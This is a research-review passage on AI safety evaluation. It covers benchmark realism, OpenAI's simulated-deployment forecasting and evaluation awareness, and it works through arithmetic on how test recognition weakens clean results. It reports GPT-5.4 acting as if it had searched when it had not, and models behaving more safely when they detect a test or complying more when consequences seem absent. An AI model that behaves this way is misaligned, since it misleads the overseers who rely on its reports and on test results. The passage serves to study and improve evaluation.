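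Kaur measured how closely the prompts in two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble ordinary use. On two standard measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, but only about 0.06 when compared with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. This is good evidence that a clean result on these benchmarks is a poor guide to everyday conversations. But the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks, and most users are not attackers, so the low score is not evidence that they fail at their own purpose. To find out whether they resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of them, and Kaur knows of none.

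Developers can reduce the gap by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, deletes everything after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model to check each forecast.

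Across three releases of GPT-5 models, most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. A developer could rely on such a forecast when C/L is more than five times higher or lower than the forecast rate. The corresponding factor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was 20, but those experiments forecast much rarer events.

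For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They improved most on that assumption when behaviour changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs them. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had carried out a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to mismatches between the simulation and real use. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, a mismatch they have since corrected.

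Simulation is also limited by sample size. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to inputs. This would still miss failures that arise only from a new model's new capabilities, because nobody has yet had conversations that involve them.

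### Models that recognize a test

A test may also mislead because the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and it labelled simulated conversations as tests only slightly more often than real ones.

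Recognizing a test distorts the measurement only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the measured bias of almost all of them. Bharadwaj summarizes research from the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety scores. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

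Detecting a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may comply more readily with harmful requests because no real consequences seem likely. But when researchers inserted a remark about being tested partway through the reasoning of eight open models, the models' answers to questions about safety, alignment, morality and politics barely changed. The models may already have settled on an answer by then.

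Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests, then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used the test style 7 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use, and another 65 points more often. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the experiment shows that silent recognition can affect behaviour but doesn't show how often it does. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a model's internal signs of being tested can differ from what it writes, and that such signs were present before the model was trained to follow instructions. *A Model Organism for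 Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention the evaluations.

Models that recognize test prompts can make a clean test result much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of real requests and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If they fail at the same rates in the test, 520 clean requests lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to 6.8%, as before. If both kinds of model instead recognize 90% of test prompts and behave perfectly on those, their failure rates in the test fall to 0.1% and 0.05%, and the same clean result lowers the probability only to 44%. A regulator who needed 915 clean requests under the release rule would then need 9,204.

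If the unsafe model behaves better when it recognizes a test but the acceptable model does not, a clean result is misleading. The unsafe model then fails on 0.1% of test prompts while the acceptable one still fails on 0.5%, so the unsafe model is about eight times as likely to produce 520 refusals in a row. A developer who knew this would treat that result as a reason to delay the release.
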